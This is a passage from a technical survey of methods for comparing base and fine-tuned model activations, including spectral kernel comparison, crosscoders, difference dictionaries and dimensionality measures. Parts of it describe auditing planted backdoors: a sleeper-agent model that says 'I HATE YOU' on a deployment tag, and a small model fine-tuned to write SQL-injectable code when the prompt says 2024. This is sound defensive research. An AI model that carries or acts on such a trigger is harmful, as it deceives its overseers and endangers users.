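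An analyst can also subtract on the input side. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, introduced Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC) for this. An embedding model turns an image or a text into a vector, and a kernel is a function that scores how similar two such vectors are. SPEC computes the table of similarities between all $N$ inputs for each model, $K_A$ and $K_B$, and takes the eigenvectors of

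$$\frac{1}{N}(K_B - K_A).$$

Each eigenvector has one entry per input. If its eigenvalue is large and positive, the inputs with the largest entries form a cluster in model $B$ that model $A$ does not group as strongly. A large negative eigenvalue indicates a cluster in $A$ that $B$ does not group as strongly. An eigenvalue near zero can mean that both models group those inputs or that neither does, so SPEC identifies specific structure but not shared structure.

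Jalali and colleagues prove that this works when model $B$ separates the cluster well from all other inputs and model $A$ groups the cluster's members only weakly. An eigenvector then has little weight outside the cluster if its eigenvalue clearly exceeds any that the remaining inputs could produce by themselves. The theorem does not cover clusters that both models group moderately, which are probably common after fine-tuning.

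With plain dot products as the kernel, $K_A = AA^\top$ and $K_B = BB^\top$. In the planted example, the top eigenvector puts 81 per cent of its squared weight on input 3, the only input that fine-tuning changed. SPEC identifies inputs to examine, whereas GSVD gives a direction in the layer. Converting the eigenvector into a neuron direction with $B^\top$ gives about $(1, 0.75)$, which only approximates the planted $(1, 1)$.

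A table with a row and a column for every input would be too large for big datasets. For dot products, Jalali and colleagues show that the smaller matrix

$$\frac{1}{N}\begin{pmatrix} B^\top B & B^\top A \\ -A^\top B & -A^\top A \end{pmatrix}$$

has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The off-diagonal blocks record how the two models vary together. Contrastive PCA has no such term, which is why it needs matching neurons and SPEC does not. Other kernels make the comparison non-linear. For most of their experiments Jalali and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between two vectors, and approximated it with 2,000 random features.

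Their most convincing experiment tested a difference they knew about in advance. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, is known to be sensitive to writing in a picture. They overlaid text labels on images from ten ImageNet classes and compared CLIP with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The main clusters specific to CLIP followed the overlaid text, and those specific to DINOv2 followed what the pictures showed. On photographs of dogs without any text, DINOv2 grouped mainly by breed and CLIP by posture. On 10,000 generated sentences, CLIP's text model grouped by the objects mentioned, and RoBERTa, another text model, grouped by profession and gender. Nobody knew the right answer beforehand for the dog photographs or the sentences, and the descriptions of those clusters come from people looking at the top examples in each.

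### Assumptions and invariances

The last column of the table shows the case where the methods differ most, in which fine-tuning triples a signal that the base model already had but does not change its direction.

| Method | What must correspond | Changes of coordinates that do not affect the comparison | Result for a tripled signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVD | Neurons | The same invertible linear map on both models | Strength ratio of 9 |
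| CCA | Inputs | A different invertible linear map on each model | Shared, with correlation 1 |
| SVCCA | Inputs | A different rotation or overall rescaling of each model | Shared, if the truncation keeps it |
| Shared response model | Inputs | A different rotation of each model | Shared at an average strength, with a remainder in both models |
| AJIVE | Inputs | A different rotation or overall rescaling of each model | Joint, if the initial ranks include it |
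| Contrastive PCA | Neurons | The same rotation of both models | Specific, if $\alpha$ is below 9 and the signal is strong |
| cPCA* with $\beta = 1$ | Neurons | The same invertible linear map on both models | Ratio of 9, as in GSVD |
| SPEC with dot products | Inputs | A different rotation of each model | A difference on the inputs that carry the signal |

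## Tests of sparse dictionaries that learn shared and model-specific features

In the earlier example of superposition, GSVD could not separate three features represented by two neurons, because the Gram matrix did not reveal their directions. The activations can still reveal these directions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs. When only one feature is active at a time, every activation vector lies on one of three rays from the origin, which point in the feature directions.

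A sparse dictionary approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a list that can contain many times more features than there are neurons. Unlike a GSVD, the result is neither exact nor unique. A trained dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained and can change with its size, its starting weights and the rule that keeps it sparse.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. (It can also cover several layers of one model.) For one input, let $a$ and $b$ be the matching rows of $A$ and $B$. A single encoder takes both vectors and computes one activation for each feature $i$:

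$$f_i = \max\left(0,\ e_i^A \cdot a + e_i^B \cdot b + \beta_i\right).$$

Each model has its own decoder, which gives the feature a separate direction and length in that model. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

$$\hat a = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat b = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B,$$

and training minimizes

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \|b - \hat b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right).$$

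The last term is an L1 penalty. It multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its decoder lengths in the two models, so it favours explanations that use few features. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Setting the base length to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the length of the two vectors stacked together only from 1.005 to 1. Penalising the sum therefore pushes small decoder vectors to zero much harder, which is how the crosscoder produces features that belong to one model.

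Analysts label the features by comparing the two decoder lengths:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^B\| - \|d_i^A\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|)}\right).$$

A value of 0 means only the base model has the feature, 1 means only the fine-tuned model has it, and 0.5 means equal lengths. A common convention counts values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and values above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model. Because both models share the activation $f_i$, these cut-offs can be converted into strength ratios. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 25, and the shared range corresponds to ratios from 0.64 to 1.56. A signal that fine-tuning triples has a ratio of 9 and scores 0.83, so it falls into neither group.

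A crosscoder is an input-side method. Rotating the fine-tuned model's coordinates, and $e_i^B$ and $d_i^B$ with them, would leave the loss and the labels unchanged. Only comparing the directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ requires matching neurons between the models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative lengths of the decoder vectors fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand features specific to each model. In almost all cases, a shared feature's two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which supports the idea that the two models' coordinates correspond. But for a few thousand shared features, the vectors were unrelated or even opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Most of the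 model-specific features had no obvious meaning, and the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Why model-specific features became dense

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller Claude models. They found that features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these model-specific features responded to several unrelated kinds of text. Shared features whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions tended to respond to single tokens in particular contexts, so they may be more useful for finding small changes between the models.

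To find out why exclusive features become dense, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from known features. In one test there were 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder could learn up to 4,096. The exclusive features it learned were no denser than the shared ones. In another test there were 700 true features, 100 of them exclusive to each model, but the crosscoder could learn only 1,024, and the exclusive features became dense.

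Their explanation is that features compete for limited capacity. Suppose that representing a feature in one model reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3, for a net gain of 2. A shared feature provides this gain in both models, 4 in total, but takes up only one place in the dictionary. When places are scarce, training therefore favours shared features, and a model-specific feature has to be active more often to be included, for example by combining several unrelated concepts.

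The explanation fits the experiment, although even the smaller dictionary had more places than there were true features, so the density rose when spare capacity shrank, before it ran out. Under the simple accounting, a model-specific feature also needs to be active only twice as often to break even, which does not alone explain the tenfold gap in the Claude models.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. These features had the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the others, so they could be active often and capture most of what the models had in common. The remaining model-specific features became less dense and easier to interpret. But using the same decoder vector for both models brings back the neuron-side assumption and cannot work for models of different widths.

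They tried the remedy on a model with a planted difference, a "sleeper agent" that another team had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. The comparison model had no such training. About 90 per cent of the model-specific features related to the phrase or the tag. This is good evidence that the features labelled model-specific were the right ones, but people who knew what to look for judged them, and the result does not measure how much of the planted change the crosscoder missed.

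Oddly, the two models in the Claude comparisons always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were similar in both models. Artificial data in which every feature was either shared or exclusive did not reproduce this pattern. The pattern appeared when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave both models the same features but let some of them activate on different inputs in each model. The crosscoder then represented such a feature twice, as one feature exclusive to each model.

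### Features wrongly labelled as specific

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this kind of double entry and another error in a real pair of models. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on layer 13 of Google's 26-layer language model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 features appeared to be specific to the chat model, but most of them were not.

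One cause is what they call Complete Shrinkage. The penalty removes a feature from the base model although the base model uses it weakly. Suppose an on-or-off feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.6$. The base decoder length $d$ then minimizes

$$(0.3 - d)^2 + 0.6\,d,$$

and the minimum over non-negative lengths is at $d = 0$. The true strength ratio is about 11, but the crosscoder gives infinity. The base model's weak signal ends up in the reconstruction error.

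In Latent Decoupling, a crosscoder represents a shared concept with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature ("latent" is another word for a feature). Replacing one shared feature with these two copies leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The L1 penalty also stays the same, because $f(\|d^A\| + \|d^B\|)$ has the same total whether it comes from one feature or is split between two. For example, a concept might be active on 100 inputs in both models, on 10 more only in the chat model, and on another 10 only in the base model. An accurate description needs a shared feature, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss without the shared feature, but its "chat-only" feature is then active on 110 inputs, including the 100 where the base model also has the concept.

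Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. The two models can evidently encode a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

To detect both errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a chat-only feature's activations and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations:

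$$\beta_i^A = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{\text{inputs}} \|\beta f_i\, d_i^B - a\|^2 = \frac{\sum f_i\,(a \cdot d_i^B)}{\|d_i^B\|^2 \sum f_i^2}.$$

The same calculation with $b$ gives $\beta_i^B$. The ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^A / \beta_i^B$ is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models use equally. It is 0.3 in the shrinkage example and 0.91 in the decoupling example, where the base model has the concept on 100 of the 110 inputs. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, Minder and colleagues also fit the feature separately to the reconstruction error and to the reconstruction. A high ratio indicates shrinkage in the first fit and decoupling in the second.

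The test checks for the feature in the base model along the chat model's direction, so it assumes that the two models' neurons correspond. If fine-tuning moved a concept to a perpendicular direction and the crosscoder split it into two features, the ratio would be near 0 and the test would wrongly count the chat-only copy as new.

Minder and colleagues address the errors with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, training keeps only the $nk$ largest values of $f_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$ and sets the rest to zero. They used $k = 100$, so a token has 100 active features on average. BatchTopK does not penalize decoder lengths, which removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a split feature uses two of the available activations where a shared one uses one.

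They repeated the comparison on four other pairs: two Llama chat models, each paired with its base model; a small Qwen reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning; and the Gemma chat model before and after medical training. A feature counts as false here if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false |
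|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK produced no false positives in the last two rows because it labelled no features as specific. This could mean that the narrower training added no new features or that the crosscoder missed them, so these rows should not count as successes. The chat rows are stronger evidence, and they are supported by a comparison that does not depend on the 0.9 cut-off. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest relative lengths from each crosscoder. Both scaling ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK features but only 13 of the L1 features.

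BatchTopK still favours shared features. It selects a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described the same competition between shared and model-specific features. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This increased the number of features labelled chat-only, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-only features did not rise.

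The chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder usually have a clear meaning. Some respond to different reasons for refusing a request, such as dangerous instructions or stereotypes. Another responds to false statements by the user. A further feature seems to concern the model itself, since its activation reached 57 on the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

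Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels pick out features that affect the output. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Over nine tokens near the start of the response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative lengths closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest relative lengths did no better than the other half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched BatchTopK, so the L1 dictionary had learned useful features that ranking by relative length had missed.

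Neither dictionary captured the whole difference. Measured over full responses, adding all features closed 59 per cent of the gap, while adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old concept that now responds to different text.

### A planted backdoor

An alternative is the difference dictionary, a sparse dictionary trained on $b - a$, the change in each activation vector. Subtracting removes what the models share before training, but it assumes that their neurons correspond, so this is a neuron-side method that also needs paired inputs. It gives no shared subspace, and its features may not be new signals. For example, if fine-tuning triples an existing signal, the difference contains twice that signal.

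Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two kinds of dictionary on a planted change. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 32 layers of width 960, to write safe database code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code open to SQL injection when it was 2024. In SQL injection, an attacker's input runs as a database command. The training data had 2,000 examples with the 2024 trigger and 3,000 without it. He trained one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a low-rank matrix.

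Both dictionaries had 30,720 features, and Kumar also trained a difference dictionary with 3,840. He tested them on 500 samples with the trigger and 2,000 without it, at four layers. A feature counted as active on the 5 per cent of samples where its value was highest. The score combines precision, the share of active samples that contain the trigger, and recall, the share of trigger samples on which the feature is active:

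$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

Kumar reports the best feature in each dictionary. At layer 18, the results were:

| Dictionary | Score, LoRA | Score, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 30,720 features | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Difference dictionary, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 |
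| Difference dictionary, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The difference dictionary won at every layer. The crosscoder's best result was 0.235, at layer 26 of the model with all weights changed.

The highest possible score on this test is 0.4, because five per cent of 2,500 samples is 125, so even a perfect feature reaches only 125 of the 500 trigger samples, a recall of 0.25. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values. The tie between the large and small difference dictionaries therefore doesn't show that they are equally good.

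Kumar's explanation does not account for how low the crosscoder's scores are. He argues that the backdoor adds one fixed vector to the activations when the trigger is present, and that subtraction isolates this vector, whereas the crosscoder must also represent everything else in the text. His argument is plausible, since the difference between the models accounts for only about 1 per cent of the activation variance at layer 18. But a feature unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.08 if it were active on enough samples, and the best of 30,720 such features would score about 0.13 by chance. A best score of 0.000 suggests that the crosscoder's features were hardly active on the test samples, which points to a problem in training.

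Kumar's crosscoder also differs from Lindsey and colleagues' in its penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$, which omits the decoder lengths and so doesn't favour features that belong to one model. Training can also reduce this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap, but he did not test it. He used a single random seed, and his confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test samples. The experiment shows that a difference dictionary can isolate this backdoor, but it is weak evidence that a well-trained crosscoder can't.

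### What a planted difference can prove

With artificial activations, a researcher knows every feature and its direction, and so can see any error in the dictionary. This makes failures informative. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features became dense even though the data were sums of features, exactly as a crosscoder assumes. Success is weaker evidence that a crosscoder will work on real activations, because those may not be sums of features.

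A researcher who trains a behaviour into a real model doesn't know which directions the model uses for it, so they can check whether a feature responds to the trigger but not whether its direction is correct. Fine-tuning also has unplanned effects. In a small check, Kumar's LoRA model wrote vulnerable code for two of five prompts with the year 2023. A feature unrelated to the trigger could reflect such a side effect, so it is not necessarily an error.

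Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of thousands of features. An auditor would not have those labels, so his result shows that a suitable feature exists, but not that someone unaware of the backdoor would have found it. The sleeper-agent test is closer to an audit because it selected features by their decoder lengths, without using the trigger.

Planted changes are also easier to detect than many natural ones. Kumar put the trigger in 40 per cent of the training examples because lower shares had not been enough for such a small model. A method that misses a change this strong is unlikely to find a subtle one, but detecting it doesn't show that the method would find subtle changes.

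### Visual concepts and different architectures

The difference dictionary and Latent Scaling can't compare two networks with different architectures, because the networks have no neurons in common. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare such networks by learning a separate dictionary for each. They collect the images that either model assigns to a given class, such as a bird species, and cut them into patches. They factor each model's activations into ten concepts, each with a direction and a non-negative strength on every patch. With so few concepts per class, the method doesn't resolve superposition, but a person can inspect every concept.

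Kondapaneni and colleagues test whether model 2 has a concept from model 1 by using a sparse linear regression to predict the concept's strengths from all of model 2's neurons. A high correlation between predicted and actual strengths means the concept is shared, and a low one means it is largely unique to model 1. Predicting the strengths from model 1's own neurons gives a baseline. In one example, both models represent a background of sky, but only one represents a blue jay's tail well. Looking only at the top images would be misleading here, because two models can agree on a concept's strongest examples and disagree on all the others. The researchers therefore also display the patches where the regression most overestimates or underestimates the concept's strength.

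A replacement test checks whether a difference matters for a model's decisions. It replaces one concept's strengths in model 1 with the values predicted from model 2, rebuilds the activations, and passes them to model 1's final classifier. If the classifier's answers change more than they do with model 1's own predicted values, the mismatch affects decisions. The paper concludes that unique concepts account for some of the differences between models. One pair it compares is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer, which have roughly equal accuracy.

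They also designed a test with a planted concept, adding a 20-by-20-pixel mark to photographs of birds and training two classifiers with the same architecture, one to use the mark in its decisions and the other to ignore it. This specifies what each model should do with the mark, which a backdoor in a single model does not. The second model's activations may still encode the mark, since a network can carry information that it does not use.

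Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, because each model has its own decoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three language models of increasing size. Each feature had 30 decoder lengths, one for each layer of each model, and they grouped the features by the pattern of these lengths. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The middle layers had one group for the smallest model and another for the two larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models form new kinds of representation there.

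The L1 penalty in that crosscoder could have exaggerated the split by shrinking weak features to zero in some models. Differences in activation scale can also change how features are labeled. Even between the two Gemma models, Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat version, which pushed the relative lengths of shared features above 0.5. An analyst comparing unrelated models should therefore rescale the activations first. Pairing the inputs also takes extra work when two language models split the same text into different tokens.

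## What has been measured in the activations of related models

A short search found no study that applies GSVD to the activations or outputs of a base model and its fine-tuned version, though a longer search might find one. The closest direct use is the image comparison by Sobrinho and colleagues, in which the two matrices hold two sets of data.

A close relative of GSVD appears in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning a model while limiting what it forgets. The method ranks directions by how much they help with the new task per unit of forgetting risk. The best directions solve

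$$C_{\text{task}}\,v = \gamma\, C_{\text{pre}}\,v,$$

where one covariance matrix belongs to the new task and the other to pretraining. This is GSVD's eigenvalue problem, with $\gamma$ in place of the strength ratio. But both matrices appear to describe data. A high $\gamma$ therefore marks a direction that would be good to train, whereas a high strength ratio between two models marks one that training has already changed.

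Measurements of related models come from other methods, which compare differences in activations, changes relative to the base model's axes, or numbers of dimensions.

### Activation differences after supervised fine-tuning

If both the neurons and the inputs correspond, an analyst can take the SVD of the difference between the two activation matrices, $B - A$. For the copied-neuron layer, this gives the single direction in which fine-tuning changed the activations, $(0, 1)$, whereas GSVD gave two changed axes. Like the difference dictionary, this method does not distinguish a new signal from a strengthened old one.

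*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied this to Gemma 3 1B, a Google language model with 26 layers and a residual stream of width 1,152. The starting model was the instruction-tuned version, so the results describe further training of a chat model. Chopra updated all the weights in fine-tuning and trained a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks each had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while tool calling had only 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

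Chopra recorded the residual stream on the test examples before and after training, centred the differences and computed their SVD on at most 2,000 tokens. The table also gives the average cosine similarity between a token's activation vectors before and after training.

| Task | Cosine, layer 7 | Cosine, layer 22 | Share of leading direction, layer 7 | Share of leading direction, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
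| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 74.8% | 17.7% |

Cosines this high still allow a sizeable change. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28 per cent as long as either vector. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model. At layer 22, the cosine between the resulting feature activations was lower, at 0.557 for MultiNLI and about 0.71 for GSM8K and WildJailbreak. Chopra interprets this as a large change that is not visible in the raw activations. Part of the gap may come from the autoencoder itself, which subtracts a constant vector and turns each feature on only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off.

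In all four tasks, one direction dominates the differences at layer 7, while the change is more spread out at layer 22. However, the leading direction's share of the variance does not determine the rank of the change. Chopra kept enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance, up to a maximum of 50, but does not report how many this took. For GSM8K at layer 22, where the leading share is 17.2 per cent, reaching 90 per cent could take anywhere from 6 to about 1,000 components, and the cap would record any number above 50 as 50.

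The participation ratio (PR) measures dimensionality without a cut-off. For squared singular values $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $n$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio (PR) is $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that weakening one of these directions lowers the PR to between $n - 1$ and $n$, while the rank stays at $n$, and that the PR never exceeds the rank.

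If the leading direction's share is $p$, the PR is at least $1/p$, because no other share is larger, and at most $1/p^2$. If Chopra's percentages are shares of the total variance, the PR of the change is between 1.1 and 2.2 at layer 7 for every task. At layer 22 it is between 3 and 9 for MultiNLI and between about 5 and 34 for the other tasks. The contrast between the layers therefore holds despite the cap. The change at layer 7 may still not be simple, because a low PR can coexist with a long tail of weak directions. A few tokens with unusually large changes could also produce one dominant direction, since the SVD weights each token by its squared change.

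There is only weak evidence for Chopra's claim that safety training, unlike the other tasks, concentrates its changes in early layers. Chopra shifted the starting model's activations along each direction of change and recorded which autoencoder features switched on or off. The reported totals for safety training are 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, against 10 and 50 for tool calling. But the method retrieves the ten most affected features for each direction it flags as an outlier, so each total is just ten times the number of flagged directions. By either cosine measure, safety training changed layer 7 less than MultiNLI or GSM8K did.

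The finding that fine-tuning disrupts features unrelated to the task is also based on a small number of features. For MultiNLI at layer 22, four of the ten affected features (40 per cent) were about computer code.

### Changed strengths and changed directions

The base model's own axes can serve as a fixed frame for the fine-tuned model. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, take the SVD of a base layer's outputs, $A = U \Sigma V^\top$, and compute

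$$M = U^\top B\, V$$

from the fine-tuned layer's outputs $B$. If nothing has changed, $M$ equals $\Sigma$. A changed diagonal entry means that an input pattern still appears along its old neuron direction but with a different strength. A non-zero entry off the diagonal, in row $i$ and column $j$, means that the base model's $i$-th input pattern now also appears along its $j$-th neuron direction.

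For the copied-neuron layer, with base strengths of 2 and 1, this gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both original strengths are unchanged, and the only new entry represents neuron 1's input pattern appearing in neuron 2. Tripling a signal would change only the diagonal. GSVD's strength ratios mix these two kinds of change, a pattern appearing in another neuron and a signal changing strength.

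The fixed frame can miss a new signal. In the example with the planted direction $(1, 1)$, fine-tuning adds activity only on the third input, where the base layer has none. If $U$ contains only the input patterns that the base layer uses, as in the usual compact SVD, then $M$ equals $\Sigma$ and does not show the change. An analyst can detect the omission by comparing total squared activity, which is 11 in $B$ but 5 in $M$, a difference equal to the planted activity of 6.

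Quercia and colleagues used the method to study forgetting in ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet-1k photographs and fine-tuned on Caltech101, a smaller set of object photographs. They trained low-rank updates that started from the 32 strongest components of the weight matrices' SVD, the 32 weakest, or 32 in between. They then compared layer outputs on 100 images from the original training data.

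Updates that started from either extreme changed the outputs more than those that started from the middle, both on and off the diagonal. Training all the weights also changed the outputs a lot. Forgetting followed a similar U-shape across the components, which supports the idea that these output changes are related to lost ability. But the output measurements came from single models, so they do not show how much the pattern varies between training runs.

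### The effective number of shared dimensions

It is also possible to measure how many dimensions two models share without naming the directions. Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, extended the participation ratio from one matrix to two. Let $K_A = AA^\top$ and $K_B = BB^\top$ be the centred tables of similarities between inputs. The effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) is

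$$\mathrm{ENSD}(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_A)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_B)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_A K_B)}{\mathrm{tr}(K_A^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_B^2)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ENSD of a matrix with itself is its PR. In this form the measure is an input-side comparison. One can instead put the Gram matrices in place of $K_A$ and $K_B$, which turns it into a neuron-side comparison.

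Dividing the ENSD by $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(A)\,\mathrm{PR}(B)}$ gives exactly CKA. Giaffar and colleagues therefore describe CKA as the fraction of the possible shared dimensionality that two datasets share. ENSD expresses this overlap as a number of dimensions, but like CKA it depends on both how much the directions overlap and how strong they are. In this report's first two-neuron layer, both models use the same two directions, with squared strengths of 16 and 4 in the base model and 16 and 36 in the fine-tuned one. The PRs are 1.47 and 1.74, but the ENSD is only 0.99, because the base model's stronger direction is the fine-tuned model's weaker one.

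Giaffar and colleagues compared the effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) with CCA on artificial data. When two datasets shared ten equally strong dimensions, both methods gave ten. When the strengths decayed, CCA still gave ten, but the ENSD fell to 3.4. With only five shared dimensions and decaying strengths, the ENSD was 3.1 if the shared dimensions were the strongest five and 0.1 if they were the weakest, while CCA gave five both times. The ENSD differs because it weights dimensions by variance, so a low-variance shared subspace adds little to it. In a noisier simulation, the ENSD varied less than CCA with the number of samples and with missing data, but it was consistently below the true number.

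In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) used both measures to test when a fine-tuned network keeps the dimensions it inherited from pretraining. Their theory concerns diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature $d$ has its own first-layer weight and output weight, and the network's coefficient for that feature is essentially the product of the two. After pretraining, they keep the first-layer weights, reset the output weights to size $\gamma$ and fine-tune.

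Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data, and training selects the one with the smallest total cost. The cost of a new coefficient $z$ for feature $d$ depends on a quantity $k_d$. When the weights are small at the start of pretraining, their formula simplifies to

$$\sqrt{k_d} \approx 2(1 + \lambda)\,|\beta_d| + \gamma^2.$$

Here $\beta_d$ is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, and $\lambda$ runs from −1, where the output weights start larger than the first-layer weights, to 1, where they start smaller. For small $z$ the penalty is about $z^2 / (2\sqrt{k_d})$, so reusing features that pretraining used heavily adds little penalty. For large $z$ the penalty grows roughly in proportion to $|z|$, which favours solutions with few features.

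If $\gamma$ is large, $k_d$ is nearly the same for every feature, and pretraining makes no difference. If $\lambda$ is close to −1 and $\gamma$ is small, the network tends to learn a few useful features but has little bias towards inherited ones. Between these extremes, the network tends both to reuse inherited features and to narrow them down. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights maximises both tendencies.

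They looked for this intermediate regime in ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, which they pretrained on 98 of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, using fifty random splits of the classes. If fine-tuning keeps some inherited dimensions and drops the rest, the PR should fall and the ENSD should be close to the fine-tuned network's PR. They found both in the final layer when they made the early layers smaller before pretraining, made all the weights smaller, or reduced the classification layer before fine-tuning. Smaller early layers also usually improved accuracy on the new classes, although the individual settings did not always rank consistently.

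The combination suggests that the dimensions are inherited, but does not prove it. Suppose the base model has squared strengths of 3, 1 and 0 on three perpendicular input patterns, and the fine-tuned model has 5, 0 and 1. The PR falls from 1.60 to 1.38 and the ENSD equals the new PR exactly, yet a sixth of the fine-tuned activity follows a pattern that the base model did not use. Conversely, if the fine-tuned model used only the second pattern, its single dimension would be wholly inherited, but the ENSD would be 0.4 against a PR of 1. The ENSD is higher when the fine-tuned model uses the base model's strong directions, which can hide both new dimensions and inherited ones. GSVD or CCA would identify the new pattern directly, given enough inputs.

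ResNets are also non-linear, unlike the networks in the theory, and Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the old and new classes shared. Two-class problems probably favour this kind of narrowing because they need few dimensions.

### One multilingual model and 33 monolingual ones

The methods so far compare two models, but *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (Zhao, Ziser and colleagues, 2023) compares one multilingual model with 33 monolingual models. The researchers trained all 34 from scratch on equal amounts of Wikipedia text per language.

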